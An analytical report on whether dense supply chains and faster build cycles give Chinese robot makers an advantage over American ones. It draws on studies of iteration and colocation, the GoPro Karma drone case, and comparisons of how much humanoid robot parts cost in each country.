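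A team that changes one part per cycle can get stuck improving a poor design. For example, a robot's leg might use a small motor and a high-ratio strain-wave reducer. Swapping only the reducer for a low-ratio planetary gear makes the joint too weak, and swapping only the motor for a larger one makes the leg heavier and may break the reducer, so the team will reject both changes. Yet changing the motor, the gear and the control software together produces a quasi-direct drive, which may suit a running robot better. More cycles won't lead the team to that design unless someone plans the larger change. A cluster has a better chance of finding it because its companies can start from different designs, but that advantage disappears if they all buy the same joints from the same supplier.

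## What studies find about iteration and proximity

Studies give more support to the claim that repeated trials speed up development than to the claim that nearby suppliers do. Researchers testing either claim have to rule out good management as the cause, and they succeed to different degrees. A well-run company may test its products more often, settle near good suppliers and finish projects sooner simply because it is well run. If so, a weaker company that moved to Shenzhen or built twice as many prototypes might gain very little.

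### Repeated trials in computer and chip projects

*Accelerating adaptive processes* (Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, 1995) compared 72 product development projects in the computer industry worldwide and distinguished two ways to work faster. A team using "compression" shortens a planned series of steps by involving suppliers, designing on computers and starting each step before the previous one ends. A team using an "experiential" strategy learns as it goes, by working through many versions of the design, testing extensively and setting frequent milestones, with a powerful leader and members from several departments.

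The experiential strategy, which relied on repeated trials, was associated with faster development. Compression was associated with faster development only in mature parts of the industry, and rewarding teams for keeping to the schedule didn't help. Humanoid robots have no standard design yet, so they resemble the less mature parts of the industry, where repeated trials worked better.

The same result poses a problem for the argument about suppliers, because Eisenhardt and Tabrizi counted supplier involvement as part of compression. But involving a supplier in a project is different from buying parts from one. A robot maker can order a custom gear from a workshop across town without asking the workshop to help design the robot, and the study doesn't show whether getting that gear quickly would save time.

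Comparing projects also does little to separate the effect of testing from the effect of good management. A powerful leader might insist on more tests and also get decisions made quickly, in which case the tests would seem to have caused speed that came from the leader. Another limitation is that the study measured speed, and a product that reaches the market early isn't necessarily good or cheap.

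*Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) compares projects that used two kinds of chip, which differ in how much a design change costs. An engineer can reprogram an electrically programmable logic device at a desk, so trying a new version costs little. An application-specific integrated circuit is made for one design, and a factory has to produce every new version, which takes much longer. In comparable projects, teams with programmable chips went through many prototypes and outperformed teams with application-specific chips by a factor of 2.2, measured in person-months of work.

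The programmable chips shortened the build cycle without moving anyone closer to a factory, so the result supports the claim that shorter cycles help but doesn't show whether a dense supply chain is a good way to shorten them. However, the teams weren't assigned their chips at random. Application-specific chips usually suit products sold in large numbers, since each chip is cheaper once the design is finished. A team planning to sell a million units has good reason to check its work more carefully, and that checking may account for some of the extra months.

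Thomke concluded that engineers should switch from simulation to prototypes when simulation becomes the more expensive way to find faults, rather than always build more prototypes. Simulation finds the easy faults cheaply, but each remaining fault costs more to find. As an invented example, suppose a prototype costs $10,000 and reveals five faults, or $2,000 per fault. The team should keep simulating until the next fault would cost more than $2,000 to find on the computer. If a nearby workshop halves the price of the prototype, the team should switch at $1,000 per fault and start building earlier.

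Engineers don't always switch from simulation to prototypes at the right time. Some chip designers in Thomke's research gave up simulation too early because the time set aside for it had run out, according to INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998), a press release from the journal's publisher. Rivalry between simulation and prototype teams also interfered with the timing. A large number of prototypes therefore doesn't by itself show whether a company is learning quickly or finding faults it could have found in simulation.

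### Experiments on how people design

An experiment can avoid the problem of well-run companies by randomly assigning who iterates. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) asked 28 university students to protect a raw egg from a fall using materials such as pipe cleaners, rubber bands and foam. Each student had 25 minutes to design a container and another 15 to build the final version from fresh supplies.

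One randomly chosen group received a carton of eggs and encouragement to start test drops after five minutes. The other group received a single egg and couldn't test anything before the end. The researchers then dropped each finished container from one foot, two feet and so on until the egg cracked. The table shows the average height the eggs survived.

| Students | With test drops | Without test drops |
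|---|---|---|
| Had done an egg drop before | 8.7 feet | 3.8 feet |
| Had never done one | 4.3 feet | 2.8 feet |
| All | 6.1 feet | 3.3 feet |

Students who tested did almost twice as well as those who didn't, and beginners who tested did about as well as experienced students who didn't. Testing seemed to help experienced students more, perhaps because they were better at working out why an egg had broken, but the sample is too small to be sure that they benefited more than beginners.

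The experiment compared running several tests with running none. American robot makers already test their machines, so what matters for them is the gain from testing more often. Later trials usually achieve less than earlier ones, so going from 11 build cycles a year to 30 should help less than going from zero to four.

Practice may also explain the students' improvement. Those who tested had often built the same container several times, and Dow and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have become better at building it. In a factory, that kind of practice would count as a benefit of scale, so the effects of scale and speed are hard to separate even in a 40-minute experiment.

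Testing did little to make the students try different ideas, and most chose one design early and kept improving it. One student braced the egg inside a wooden frame, then added a platform and a parachute after the frame failed at one foot. The container kept failing from low heights, and the student did not realize during the tests that the frame could be cracking the egg. A robot maker can get stuck on a poor leg design in the same way, even if its parts arrive quickly.

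*Changing ways we do prototyping*, a summary written for a university course, describes an experiment by Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) in which participants designed online advertisements. Some produced a draft, received feedback and revised it, while others produced several drafts before receiving any feedback. The second group's advertisements were more varied, got more clicks and received higher ratings from experts.

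This supports ordering several versions of a part at once when deliveries are slow, although extra robot parts cost far more than extra drafts of an advertisement.

### Laboratories close to factories

Delgado (2020) examined 27 groups of related industries in the United States between 1998 and 2015 and found significant overlap between the locations of innovation and production in many of them. This doesn't show that either one helps the other, because skilled workers or good universities could attract both to the same places.

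Fort, Keller and colleagues (2020), in *Colocation of Production and Innovation*, had much more detailed data. They mapped the sites of all US companies from 1977 to 2016, linked the companies to their patents, and measured the distance between each company's closest factory and research site. They then compared the same company at different times:

- Sites within 5 miles of each other: about 13 percent more patents than when they were over 60 miles apart
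- Sites 5 to 60 miles apart: about 8 percent more patents than when they were over 60 miles apart

Comparing a company with itself over time controls for lasting differences in quality, such as consistently good management, but not for changes within the company. A company with an ambitious new product might open a laboratory beside its factory and file more patents in the same years, even if the short distance contributed nothing. Fort and colleagues labelled their results preliminary and planned to address part of this problem in a later draft.

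The effect, if real, is modest. In the simple cycle-time model, a nearby supplier let a company complete 2.6 times as many cycles, whereas here a nearby factory is associated with 13 percent more patents. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a 13 percent difference gives little reason to expect proximity alone to transform a company's research. Much of the benefit also remained at distances of up to an hour's drive, so a robot maker might gain nearly as much from having its factory in the same region as from having it on the same street.

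Other results in the paper show that companies can innovate without making things. Manufacturing companies received 91 percent of US patents in 1977 and 54 percent in 2016. Companies that stopped manufacturing in the 1990s and 2000s kept patenting at their previous pace. Those that stopped between 2007 and 2011 obtained far more patents per worker afterwards, while their imports from China surged. Fort and colleagues suggest that these companies may have moved assembly to China and continued to invent in the United States.

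The evidence that distance matters is stronger when people can't choose where they work. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2019) uses outside constraints on where scientists' laboratories could go, which largely removes the problem that good collaborators choose to be near each other. Catalini concluded that sharing a location affects how often scientists collaborate, what they work on and how good the work is. This fits Marshall's idea that know-how spreads locally, but the study doesn't test whether nearby suppliers shorten the build cycle, because university scientists don't have to wait for parts such as gearboxes.

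### Taiwanese companies that moved production to China

A policy change in Taiwan provides the most direct test of what happens when production moves away from design. Taiwan had restricted its companies' investments in China for fear of becoming dependent on the Chinese economy. In November 2001 a new government lifted the ban on making 122 types of high-tech product in China, including laptops and mobile phones, but kept it for others. Production moved there quickly, while most research stayed in Taiwan.

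Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?*, followed 484 Taiwanese electronics companies as production moved to China. They matched the companies' US patents to 181 product categories and used Chinese customs records to see which products the companies' subsidiaries exported. This let them compare products a company had moved to China with products the same managers had kept in Taiwan.

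A simple comparison found no harm from moving production. Products whose exports from China grew faster also had slightly more new patents, though the difference could easily be chance. But a company with a popular laptop has reason both to open a Chinese factory and to do more research on laptops. Branstetter and colleagues therefore used only the part of the increase in exports that the new policy could explain. The result reversed:

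- Estimated elasticity of new patents with respect to exports from China: −0.40 to −0.47
- Effect of doubling those exports: 2^(−0.40) to 2^(−0.47) ≈ 0.76 to 0.72

If a company doubled its production of a product in China, as measured by exports, it would have about a quarter fewer new patents related to that product than otherwise. Branstetter and colleagues describe a 40 to 47 percent decline for a 100 percent increase, which assumes that the effect scales linearly.

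Almost all of the decline was in patents on products, while patents on processes showed no clear fall. If engineers suffer from being far from the factory, they should find it hardest to improve the manufacturing process, so the decline doesn't look like the loss of know-how that Pisano and Shih warned about. Branstetter and colleagues think the companies changed their priorities. Once cheap Chinese production let them compete on price, they had less reason to pay for a better product.

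The companies also shifted some of their research to related categories that the policy hadn't affected, where patents increased, mainly on products. A manager at one company described having "built the chicken in China" and feeding it with new products from Taiwan. Bernard, Fort and colleagues similarly found in *Heterogeneous Globalization, Offshoring, and Reorganization* that firms that moved production to low-wage countries shifted workers from manufacturing to innovation and technology jobs.

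Several checks weaken the Taiwanese result. The decline is large when Branstetter and colleagues compare the newly permitted products with those that remained banned, such as aircraft engine components, but it disappears when they use products that companies had always been free to make in China as the comparison. They argue that companies had probably already adjusted their research on these unrestricted products. That is possible, but ordinary electronics seem a fairer comparison for laptops than aircraft engine components do.

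The result also depends heavily on Foxconn. Excluding it lowers the estimated effect of doubling production in China from 25 to 15 percent for the period to 2007. A separate comparison with Japanese and Korean companies working on the same technologies also shows fewer Taiwanese patents, but the gap narrowed every year and was no longer statistically significant by 2011.

Separation could do more damage to a Californian robot company with a factory in Shenzhen than to the Taiwanese companies in the study. Taiwanese engineers were close to their Chinese factories and mostly shared a language with the people running them, while the Californian company faces a longer trip and a larger time difference. However, the study counts patents and doesn't record how long a design took, and a company could patent less and still bring out new models faster.

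### When location changes which design pays

Moving a factory can also change which inventions are worth pursuing. In *Changing Paths*, Fuchs and Kirchain (2007) studied companies that made optical components for telecommunications, including the laser that produces a light signal and the modulator that encodes data in it. Companies could make the two separately and package them together, or combine them on one chip in a newer design. The combined design took less labour and material to assemble, but only about 2 percent of the chips worked.

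Fuchs and Kirchain visited factories, conducted more than 100 interviews and built a cost model of each production step. *Design for Location* describes data from ten manufacturers covering over 150 steps per design. The model changes the location while keeping the design and the manufacturer's skill the same, so that differences in how well companies are run don't affect the comparison. The table shows the saving per unit compared with making the parts separately in the US, at 30,000 units a year. "Developing East Asia" here means mainland China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand.

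| Design | Made in the US | Made in developing East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Separate laser and modulator | – | $193 |
| Combined on one chip | $92 | $276, if as many chips worked as in the US |

A company that stayed in the US would choose the combined design, but it could save about $100 more by moving to Asia and continuing to make the old one. Seven of the eight American manufacturers moved. The combined design was important for future computer chips, so the moves may have slowed its development.

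Making the combined design in Asia would have been the cheapest option, as the last cell in the table shows, but the companies couldn't do it because their engineers needed to be near the production line. An American factory could go whole days without producing a working chip, and engineers had to visit the line several times a day to find out why. They often couldn't test a chip fully until after final assembly, so they didn't know which step had caused a fault. One company sent a whole team of assembly workers to Asia for two weeks to teach their technique, without success.

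A broken machine in an Asian factory could also stand idle for one to three days because the experts who could repair it were in the US or Japan. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the wait in a build cycle, although the factory was waiting for expertise rather than a part.

The figures for laser chips in Asia are estimates, because none of the companies that supplied data made the chips there. Fuchs and Kirchain based the estimates on differences they had seen in later assembly work, and used an average wage of $2.60 an hour, compared with $15 in the US. Chinese wages and skills have risen a great deal since. The engineers who know how to fix production lines for motors and gearboxes may now be in China, in which case the same reasoning would favour developing new designs there.

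Low costs could still lead Chinese robot makers to keep an older design for longer. For example, combining a joint's motor, gears and electronics in one unit reduces assembly work, but this saves less money where wages are low. This is only a possibility. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Fuchs has cautioned against applying one manufacturing policy to every technology, because the effects of location vary so much.

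### What carries over to robots

The findings on iteration apply best to a robot's mechanical parts. Like the students' egg containers, a robot's leg fails in ways that are hard to predict, and engineers can quickly test whether a new version is better. Thomke's results fit the electronics, where engineers can reprogram some components in minutes but have to wait for a factory to make others.

None of the studies covers software that learns from data, and a faster supply of gears does little to improve such software. Rebuilding a robot's hardware every two weeks could even slow software development, because data recorded with the old robot hand may be less useful for the new one.

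Combining mechanics, electronics and software also makes faults harder to trace. A humanoid may fall because of a worn gear, a loose connector or a badly trained controller. The optical-chip engineers had a similar problem and needed to be near the production line to solve it. By the same reasoning, a robot maker should benefit from having its mechanical, electronic and software engineers in the same building as the robots, but a company in California can arrange that without any suppliers nearby.

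Research on proximity mostly concerns a company's own sites. Fort and colleagues measured the distance between a company's factory and its research site, and Branstetter and colleagues tracked production by a company's subsidiaries. Neither study shows what a company gains from having hundreds of independent suppliers in the same city, the advantage that advocates of Shenzhen's dense supply chain emphasize. An American company that built its own workshop beside its laboratory might get much of the benefit that these studies found.

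None of the studies reviewed here measures how build cycles affect Chinese and American robot makers, and none examines a Chinese cluster. A good test would need the dates on which companies ordered parts, received them, ran tests and changed the design, along with the faults that remained after each cycle. It would also need some companies to gain or lose nearby suppliers for reasons unrelated to the companies' own quality. A new tariff could do this by forcing some American robot makers to replace their Chinese suppliers while leaving similar companies unaffected.

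## What companies report about building hardware in China and the US

Companies rarely publish records of their build cycles, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, factory visits and secondhand accounts from analysts. The best-documented case is GoPro, a Californian maker of action cameras that tried to compete with the Shenzhen drone maker DJI in 2016 and gave up in 2018. GoPro is publicly traded, so it had to publish records that we can use to check the usual account.

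### DJI and GoPro

SemiAnalysis says DJI waited hours for a part, while GoPro spent weeks on each version of its drone, the Karma. It says GoPro's engineers likely drew up a design in California, sent it to manufacturers in China and discovered problems only when the finished drone came back. SemiAnalysis gives no source for either company's times.

GoPro's *2018 Proxy Statement and Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report* (2018) supports only part of SemiAnalysis's account. The company reported that contractors in China, Japan and Malaysia did most of its manufacturing, as SemiAnalysis says, but also that it designed and developed its products in the United States, France, China and Romania. The report covers all of GoPro's products, so it's unclear whether the engineers in China worked on the Karma. If they did, part of the team was much closer to the factories than SemiAnalysis suggests.

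The dates below come from GoPro's announcements (2016, 2018) and from Faruqi & Faruqi's *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2017), in which shareholders accused GoPro of misleading them about the drone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | GoPro tells investors the Karma will reach shops in the first half of the year |
| May 2016 | GoPro postpones the launch to the holiday season to "fine-tune" features |
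| October 23, 2016 | Sales begin |
| October 28, 2016 | An owner posts the first video of a crash |
| November 8, 2016 | GoPro recalls all of the roughly 2,500 drones sold |
| February 1, 2017 | Sales resume with a redesigned battery latch |
| January 8, 2018 | GoPro announces that it will stop selling drones |

GoPro's Karma drones fell because they lost power in flight. DC Rainmaker (2017), a site that reviews sports technology, explained that the battery connector could work loose by about a millimetre. GoPro had a drone it could sell again 85 days after the recall, and DC Rainmaker's *GoPro Karma In-Depth Review* (2016) noted in an update that only the battery clip had changed. The 85 days also included finding the cause, working with two federal safety agencies and restarting production, so they don't show how long GoPro normally waited for a part.

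More build cycles might not have caught the fault before launch, because it was rare. A reporter for The Verge flew a Karma a dozen times without trouble. GoPro described the failures only as "a very small number". Suppose ten of the 2,500 drones failed in the 16 days before the recall. If GoPro had flown test drones as much as customers flew theirs, its chance of seeing at least one failure would have been:

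- 50 test drones: 1 − 0.996^50 ≈ 18 percent
- 500 test drones: 1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 87 percent

Building many copies of one version would have helped more than quickly building several versions. But the lawsuit cites owners who had to force the battery into place, and a careful tester could have noticed this problem on a single drone.

DJI also had a long head start. In The Verge's *Why GoPro's Karma drone came crashing down* (2016), the industry analyst Michael Blades said DJI had worked through four generations of its Phantom drone and a larger model to fix stability and reliability problems. DJI's early customers had complained of drones that fell from the sky or flew away. The Karma was GoPro's first drone, and according to The Verge, GoPro launched it without extensive field testing.

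GoPro had also chosen a harder design. Most camera drones carry the camera underneath, near the centre of gravity, but the Karma carried it at the front. People familiar with the project told The Verge that early tests had shown more vibration as a result, which can shake a detachable battery loose. If they were right, GoPro had seen the risk in testing and either misjudged it or ran out of time to act on it.

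DJI's and GoPro's prices were closer than SemiAnalysis suggests. It compares a $999 DJI drone with a $1,099 GoPro Karma, but the Karma's price included GoPro's best camera. The Karma also cost about $999 with a smaller camera, or about $799 without one for customers who already owned a suitable GoPro. DJI had a clearer advantage in performance. Its drone could avoid obstacles, and its battery lasted 50 percent longer, which implies about 27 minutes against the Karma's advertised 18.

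GoPro was also short of drones and money. Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush had expected it to sell 150,000 Karmas by the end of 2016, but the lawsuit alleges that it never had more than 2,500 available. GoPro reported a loss of $104 million for the quarter before the launch, with revenue down 40 percent from a year earlier. Its research spending had risen sharply, but that money also paid for new cameras, editing software and entertainment projects.

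GoPro fixed the Karma's latch and sold the drone for another year, though SemiAnalysis argues that the company could probably have fixed the drone but "simply didn't have the time". GoPro said the Karma reached second place in its price band in 2017. When GoPro left the market, it blamed thin margins in an extremely competitive business and "a hostile regulatory environment" in Europe and the United States. SemiAnalysis leaves out the regulatory reason. Stricter rules would have threatened DJI's sales too, so the margins probably mattered more.

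Thin margins point towards scale as an explanation. SemiAnalysis says that DJI undercut its rivals by producing in huge quantities, but also uses DJI as evidence for rapid iteration. DJI's earlier generations support the claim that experience improves a product, but they don't show that nearby suppliers made the difference, because DJI gained some of that experience by starting sooner. Yuneec, another Chinese drone maker, had been through the same early failures and could also buy parts in China. DJI still ended up with more than 80 percent of the world market, so access to Chinese suppliers wasn't enough to keep up with DJI.

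### How long robot makers wait for parts

Accounts from robot makers are more recent but harder to check. Qiuyu Chen, a robotics researcher, visited companies in China and then went on to San Francisco. Chen's impression as a visitor, described in *Robotics Ecosystems, from Shenzhen to SF*, was that almost everything needed for a robot prototype is within 30 miles in Shenzhen, and that one iteration "might just take a few days". When Chen mentioned an actuator supplier to a friend there, the supplier turned out to be next door.

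*Shenzhen district powers dense robot innovation ecosystem* (Seibo, 2026) describes a "same-day closed-loop" supply chain in Shenzhen's Nanshan district, in which companies can design, source parts, build a prototype, test it and assemble it in a single day. The article is promotional and names no product that a company developed this way.

The table compares these claims with others about DJI, GoPro and Chinese robot companies.

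| What the company was waiting for | Place | Reported time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to one humanoid component | Shenzhen | 2 hours | EngineAI's co-founder, in China Daily |
| Any drone part | Shenzhen | Hours | SemiAnalysis, about DJI |
| Complete cycle, product not named | Nanshan, Shenzhen | 1 day | Seibo |
| One iteration of a robot prototype | Shenzhen | A few days | *Robotics Ecosystems, from Shenzhen to SF* |
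| New version of a circuit board | China | 1–2 weeks | Head of the touch-sensor firm Paxini, on a government website |
| One version of a drone | California and Asian factories | Several weeks | SemiAnalysis, about GoPro |

Some of the differences between rows come from what each person was timing. An engineer might adjust a bracket in two hours, but a robot that needs a new circuit board can't complete its cycle in a day if the board takes one to two weeks. A company could honestly quote either time, and the shorter one sounds more impressive.

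The only American time in the table is SemiAnalysis's estimate for GoPro, which covers a whole drone from a decade ago and so isn't comparable to the time for a single component in Shenzhen. American companies can also make simple parts quickly. Protolabs, a Minnesota manufacturer, advertises machined parts in as little as one day. Like the Shenzhen figures, this is a seller's best case. It also doesn't cover a custom motor or reducer, which takes more than one machine to make.

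There is better evidence that American startups find it slow to get specialised parts. The Information's *Why U.S. Robotics Startups Are Stuffing Parts From China in Luggage* describes a San Francisco investor who flew to Shenzhen with a shopping list from friends at robot companies. At Huaqiangbei, the city's electronics market, the investor bought parts that control motion, manage power and carry signals, then took them home in a suitcase.

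Few people would make this trip if the same parts were easy to get in California. A distant company can shorten the wait for parts by paying for someone to fly over and carry them back, but this helps less with custom parts, which market stalls don't stock.

Tony Zhao, who runs the Californian company Sunday Robotics, gives the clearest American admission of being slower. "The iteration speed, the US is losing there," Zhao said in WIRED's *Your First Humanoid Robot Coworker Will Probably Be Chinese* (2026). Zhao gave no times for comparison, and access to nearby parts was only one of the concerns behind the remark. Chinese companies also have a labour advantage because they can hire more people to guide robots by remote control and record training data.

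Zhao responded by recruiting an executive from a Chinese robot company who knows the country's suppliers. "The only way we can beat Chinese companies is to build a China team," Zhao told WIRED. If this works, an American company can get much of the benefit of a dense supply chain by moving a few people instead of its headquarters. GoPro may have tried the same idea earlier with its engineers in China, though the Karma still failed.

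### Designing joints and buying them

*Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem* (Shen, 2026) contrasts American humanoid makers that develop their own technology with Chinese ones that rely on local suppliers. In practice, companies in both countries mix the two approaches.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo visited the Shenzhen robotics company EngineAI in March 2026 and described it in Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China's Humanoid Robotics Moment*. EngineAI designs its own joints and actuators, pays other companies to make them, and assembles the robots itself. About three-quarters of its staff work in engineering. It makes some of the robots' hands and buys others, because hands are improving quickly and the company wants to be able to swap them.

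Nearby suppliers should help EngineAI improve its robots' joints, since its engineers can redesign a joint and ask a local workshop to make the next version. But the engineers also need to know what to change. Triolo describes the design and repeated improvement of the joints as the company's main intellectual property, so a rival using the same workshops wouldn't automatically get joints as good.

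Tesla designs Optimus in the United States, but Triolo lists at least six Chinese companies that analysts think Tesla is testing as suppliers of actuators, reducers, screws and sensors. Tesla hasn't confirmed the list. If the list is right, Tesla and its Chinese rivals share many suppliers, and the difference between them is how far parts and engineers have to travel.

EngineAI has also sped up work that doesn't involve parts. It used to record human movements mainly with expensive motion-capture equipment. Now it can extract them from ordinary video, convert them to fit a robot's skeleton and use them for training, which makes it much faster to teach a robot a new dance or kick. A company in California could use the same method.

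### Reaching the market sooner

A company may release products in quick succession because it develops them quickly or because it starts selling them earlier in development. EngineAI told Triolo that American companies do research for longer before selling anything, while Chinese investors push companies to move quickly from prototype to market. An executive at another leading Chinese humanoid maker said that American investors will wait three or four years for a return, but Chinese investors want a company to go public as soon as possible.

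Early sales can help engineers, because customers find faults that a small test fleet misses. But early sales make a launch date a poor measure of development time. If two companies build equally good robots at the same pace, the one that starts selling a year earlier will seem faster.

Triolo saw signs that Chinese companies were selling humanoids before they had many ordinary customers. Some had sold dozens or hundreds to research organisations, including state-backed training centres, and others to factories owned by their own investors. EngineAI's production lines could each make more than 10,000 robots a year, and the supply of parts was not limiting its output at that point. It planned to make only about 5,000 a year, apparently to get quality and costs under control first.

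Unitree has the most visible record of releasing new models frequently. After several years of selling robot dogs, it launched an adult-sized humanoid, the H1, in 2023 at around $90,000. The smaller G1 followed in 2024 at $16,000, and the still smaller R1 in 2025 at $5,900. Unitree's lowest humanoid price fell by more than 90 percent in about two years.

Part of that reduction came from making smaller robots with fewer features. The G1 and R1 are about the height of a child, so they can use smaller motors and batteries, and the cheapest R1 has no hands that can grasp. Unitree set the R1's price before it had made the robot in large numbers, so practice at assembling that model can't explain the low price. The likelier causes are a simpler design, parts that Unitree already made in volume for its other robots, and a willingness to price for future sales.

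Tesla announced its Optimus robot in 2021. In March 2026, Chinese companies pointed out to Triolo that Tesla had yet to show the third version in public. They doubted that Tesla could soon produce the robot in volume, and EngineAI didn't expect meaningful numbers until around 2028. These companies compete with Tesla, but its timetable had already slipped enough to make their doubts plausible.

Optimus, the slower product, may also be the more ambitious one. A Los Angeles Times article republished by Magzter calls Unitree's cheapest humanoid "far less sophisticated than Optimus", which Elon Musk has said will eventually cost about $20,000. In the same article, P.K. Tseng, an analyst at the research firm TrendForce, attributes China's early start to its combination of parts, factories and workers. The launch dates therefore show that Unitree reached customers first, but not which company would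 have developed the same robot faster.

### Electric cars as a comparison

Development times are easier to compare for electric cars because the products are more similar. By common industry estimates, a new Chinese electric car takes about two years to develop, roughly half as long as established foreign makers have taken. Tech Buzz China credits much of the early success of Chinese humanoid robots to suppliers that already made batteries, sensors, magnets and actuators for electric cars.

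However, car makers save time partly by reusing the chassis and battery from an earlier model, replacing some physical tests with simulation, and starting to prepare the factory before the design is finished. These methods have little to do with building prototypes more often. They resemble the "compression" that Eisenhardt and Tabrizi studied, and they suit cars because engineers know what a car has to do. Triolo notes that the uses of electric cars were never much in doubt, while humanoid makers are still looking for jobs their robots can do profitably.

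Shorter development can also miss faults that take years to appear. A simulated crash can replace a real one fairly well, but a gear or battery seal that wears out after five years may pass a short test. A robot maker that copies the car industry's timetable without its experience of which tests are safe to skip could have a problem like the Karma's.

### Who gives these accounts

Most of the people who describe fast development in Shenzhen work at companies that have survived. Triolo's tour included AgiBot, Unitree, Fourier, UBTech and EngineAI, five of the best-known humanoid makers in China. Tech Buzz China acknowledges "plenty of waste" in the Chinese industry, but company tours don't usually include businesses that have closed. Suppose 100 startups in a district can all get parts within a day, and ten succeed. A visitor who interviews those ten will hear that quick access to parts was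 essential, although the 90 that failed had it too. To learn whether it improves a company's chances, the visitor would also need to know how many similar startups survived where parts took longer to get.

Many speakers could also benefit from the views they express. Nanshan's officials want to attract companies. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the American humanoid maker Agility, told WIRED that the US government might need to support domestic manufacturing, for example with tax incentives for companies that use robots. Such incentives could increase Agility's sales.

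Chen, who had less reason to flatter Shenzhen, also saw strengths in San Francisco, including "more patience for iteration" and more room to test and fail before finding the right product. Many accounts of Chinese speed leave out this advantage. A company whose investors will pay for three years of failed prototypes can complete many build cycles even if each one is slow.

GoPro's filings are better evidence than any of these interviews, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, as GoPro's shareholders did. But the law required GoPro to report its revenue, losses and risks, not how long its engineers waited for a new propeller.

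## Parts, prices and trade restrictions

Prices are easier to check than waiting times because outsiders can ask suppliers for quotes. Estimates of what a robot would cost without China's supply chain range from a third more to almost three times as much, but they compare different things. Some compare the price of the same robot in two countries, while others try to exclude Chinese suppliers altogether.

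### Three estimates of the price gap

SemiAnalysis estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. It based the comparison on the UR5e, a cobot from the Danish company Universal Robots. But it doesn't explain how it calculated the ratio or say whether the American arm would contain Chinese parts.

No single part is likely to explain a gap that large. According to SemiAnalysis, gearboxes are the most expensive item in an industrial robot, at 14 percent of its production cost. Suppose an arm costs $10,000 to build in China, and its gearboxes cost five times as much in the US:

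- Chinese arm: $10,000, including $1,400 for gearboxes
- American arm: $10,000 + 4 × $1,400 = $15,600

That is only 1.6 times as much. For the ratio to reach 2.2, many other parts, or the labour and the factory, would also have to cost far more.

The best-known estimate of what a humanoid's parts would cost without Chinese suppliers is mostly cited secondhand. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers, compared with $46,000 with them, and credits an analysis cited by McKinsey. In the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2*, Trader Joe (2026) attributes almost the same figures to Morgan Stanley research from 2025, but describes them as the cost of "a humanoid robot" without naming Optimus. They are probably the same estimate, and neither source explains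 how the analysts priced the replacement parts.

Morgan Stanley's public summary, *Humanoids* (2025), gives a different kind of figure, around $200,000 for a humanoid in high-income countries in 2024. It also reports few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries.

The smallest price gap is for the parts of a humanoid robot with free plans, developed at the University of California, Berkeley. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes the robot and includes a parts list priced in both countries. According to Xpert.Digital, a German industry site, the parts cost $4,312 in the United States and $3,236 in China, so the American price is 1.3 times the Chinese one.

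### Where the extra cost arises

The Berkeley parts list separates the plastic parts, which builders print themselves or order from a printing service, from everything else.

| Item | US | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printed parts | $200 | $84 | $116 |
| Everything else, such as motors and electronics | $4,112 | $3,152 | $960 |
| Total | $4,312 | $3,236 | $1,076 |

Printed parts cost 2.4 times as much in the US, but they account for only 11 percent of the total price difference. The other parts cost about 30 percent more. A motor bought in the US may still be made in China, in which case the extra money pays for shipping, tariffs and the seller's margin. The comparison therefore measures the cost of buying parts in the US, not of making them there.

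The robot's design also keeps the gap small. The robot is only 0.8 metres tall, and its plastic cycloidal gearboxes replace the precision reducers that are hardest to make. Its designers chose widely available parts, and most of the ready-made ones ship within a week in both countries.

Optimus needs stronger and more precise joints. The table below shows how doing without Chinese suppliers could add $85,000 to its cost, raising it from $46,000 to $131,000. It divides the $46,000 among the robot's systems using shares within McKinsey's ranges for humanoids, such as 40 to 60 percent for actuators. It assumes that computers would cost the same, because Tesla designs its own, and that batteries would cost 24 percent more, which is SemiAnalysis's figure for North American battery packs. It also assumes that sensors, structure, wiring and cooling would double in price, but that figure is invented.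 Actuators make up the rest of the $131,000.

| System | With Chinese suppliers | Without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | $23,000 | $91,700 | 4.0 |
| Sensors | $6,900 | $13,800 | 2.0 |
| Computers | $4,600 | $4,600 | 1.0 |
| Structure | $3,200 | $6,400 | 2.0 |
| Battery | $2,800 | $3,400 | 1.2 |
| Wiring, cooling and other parts | $5,500 | $11,000 | 2.0 |
| Total, rounded | $46,000 | $131,000 | 2.8 |

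On these assumptions, actuators account for about 80 percent of the gap. Even if the price of sensors, structure, wiring and cooling tripled, actuators would have to cost 3.3 times as much as before. That seems high compared with SemiAnalysis's ratio of 2.2 for a whole robot arm, which also consists largely of motors and gearboxes.

One possible explanation is that the estimate compares Chinese parts made in volume with foreign parts made in small batches. If so, part of the gap would close as foreign suppliers made more parts. At the typical learning rate of 20 percent, a supplier would have to raise its cumulative output about 74-fold to cut its costs to a quarter. A workshop that has made only 500 robot joints could do that much more easily than a maker of car parts.

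### Cheap designs and cheap parts

A robot's design can affect its cost more than the origin of its parts does. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for $27,300 before tax with a gross margin of 67 percent, so making it costs about $9,000. The parts for Optimus Gen 2 cost about five times as much, even with Chinese suppliers. That difference is larger than the estimated 2.8-fold increase in the cost of Optimus without Chinese suppliers, although the G1 is much smaller and weaker, so the two robots aren't substitutes.

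The G1 estimate has a clearer basis than the others. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis examined the robot's design, spoke to makers of every component and checked prices with several buyers and sellers. They have also heard of G1s selling for well under $20,000. The $13,500 price that American researchers give is probably for the basic version. Even at that price, Unitree would cover a production cost of $9,000.

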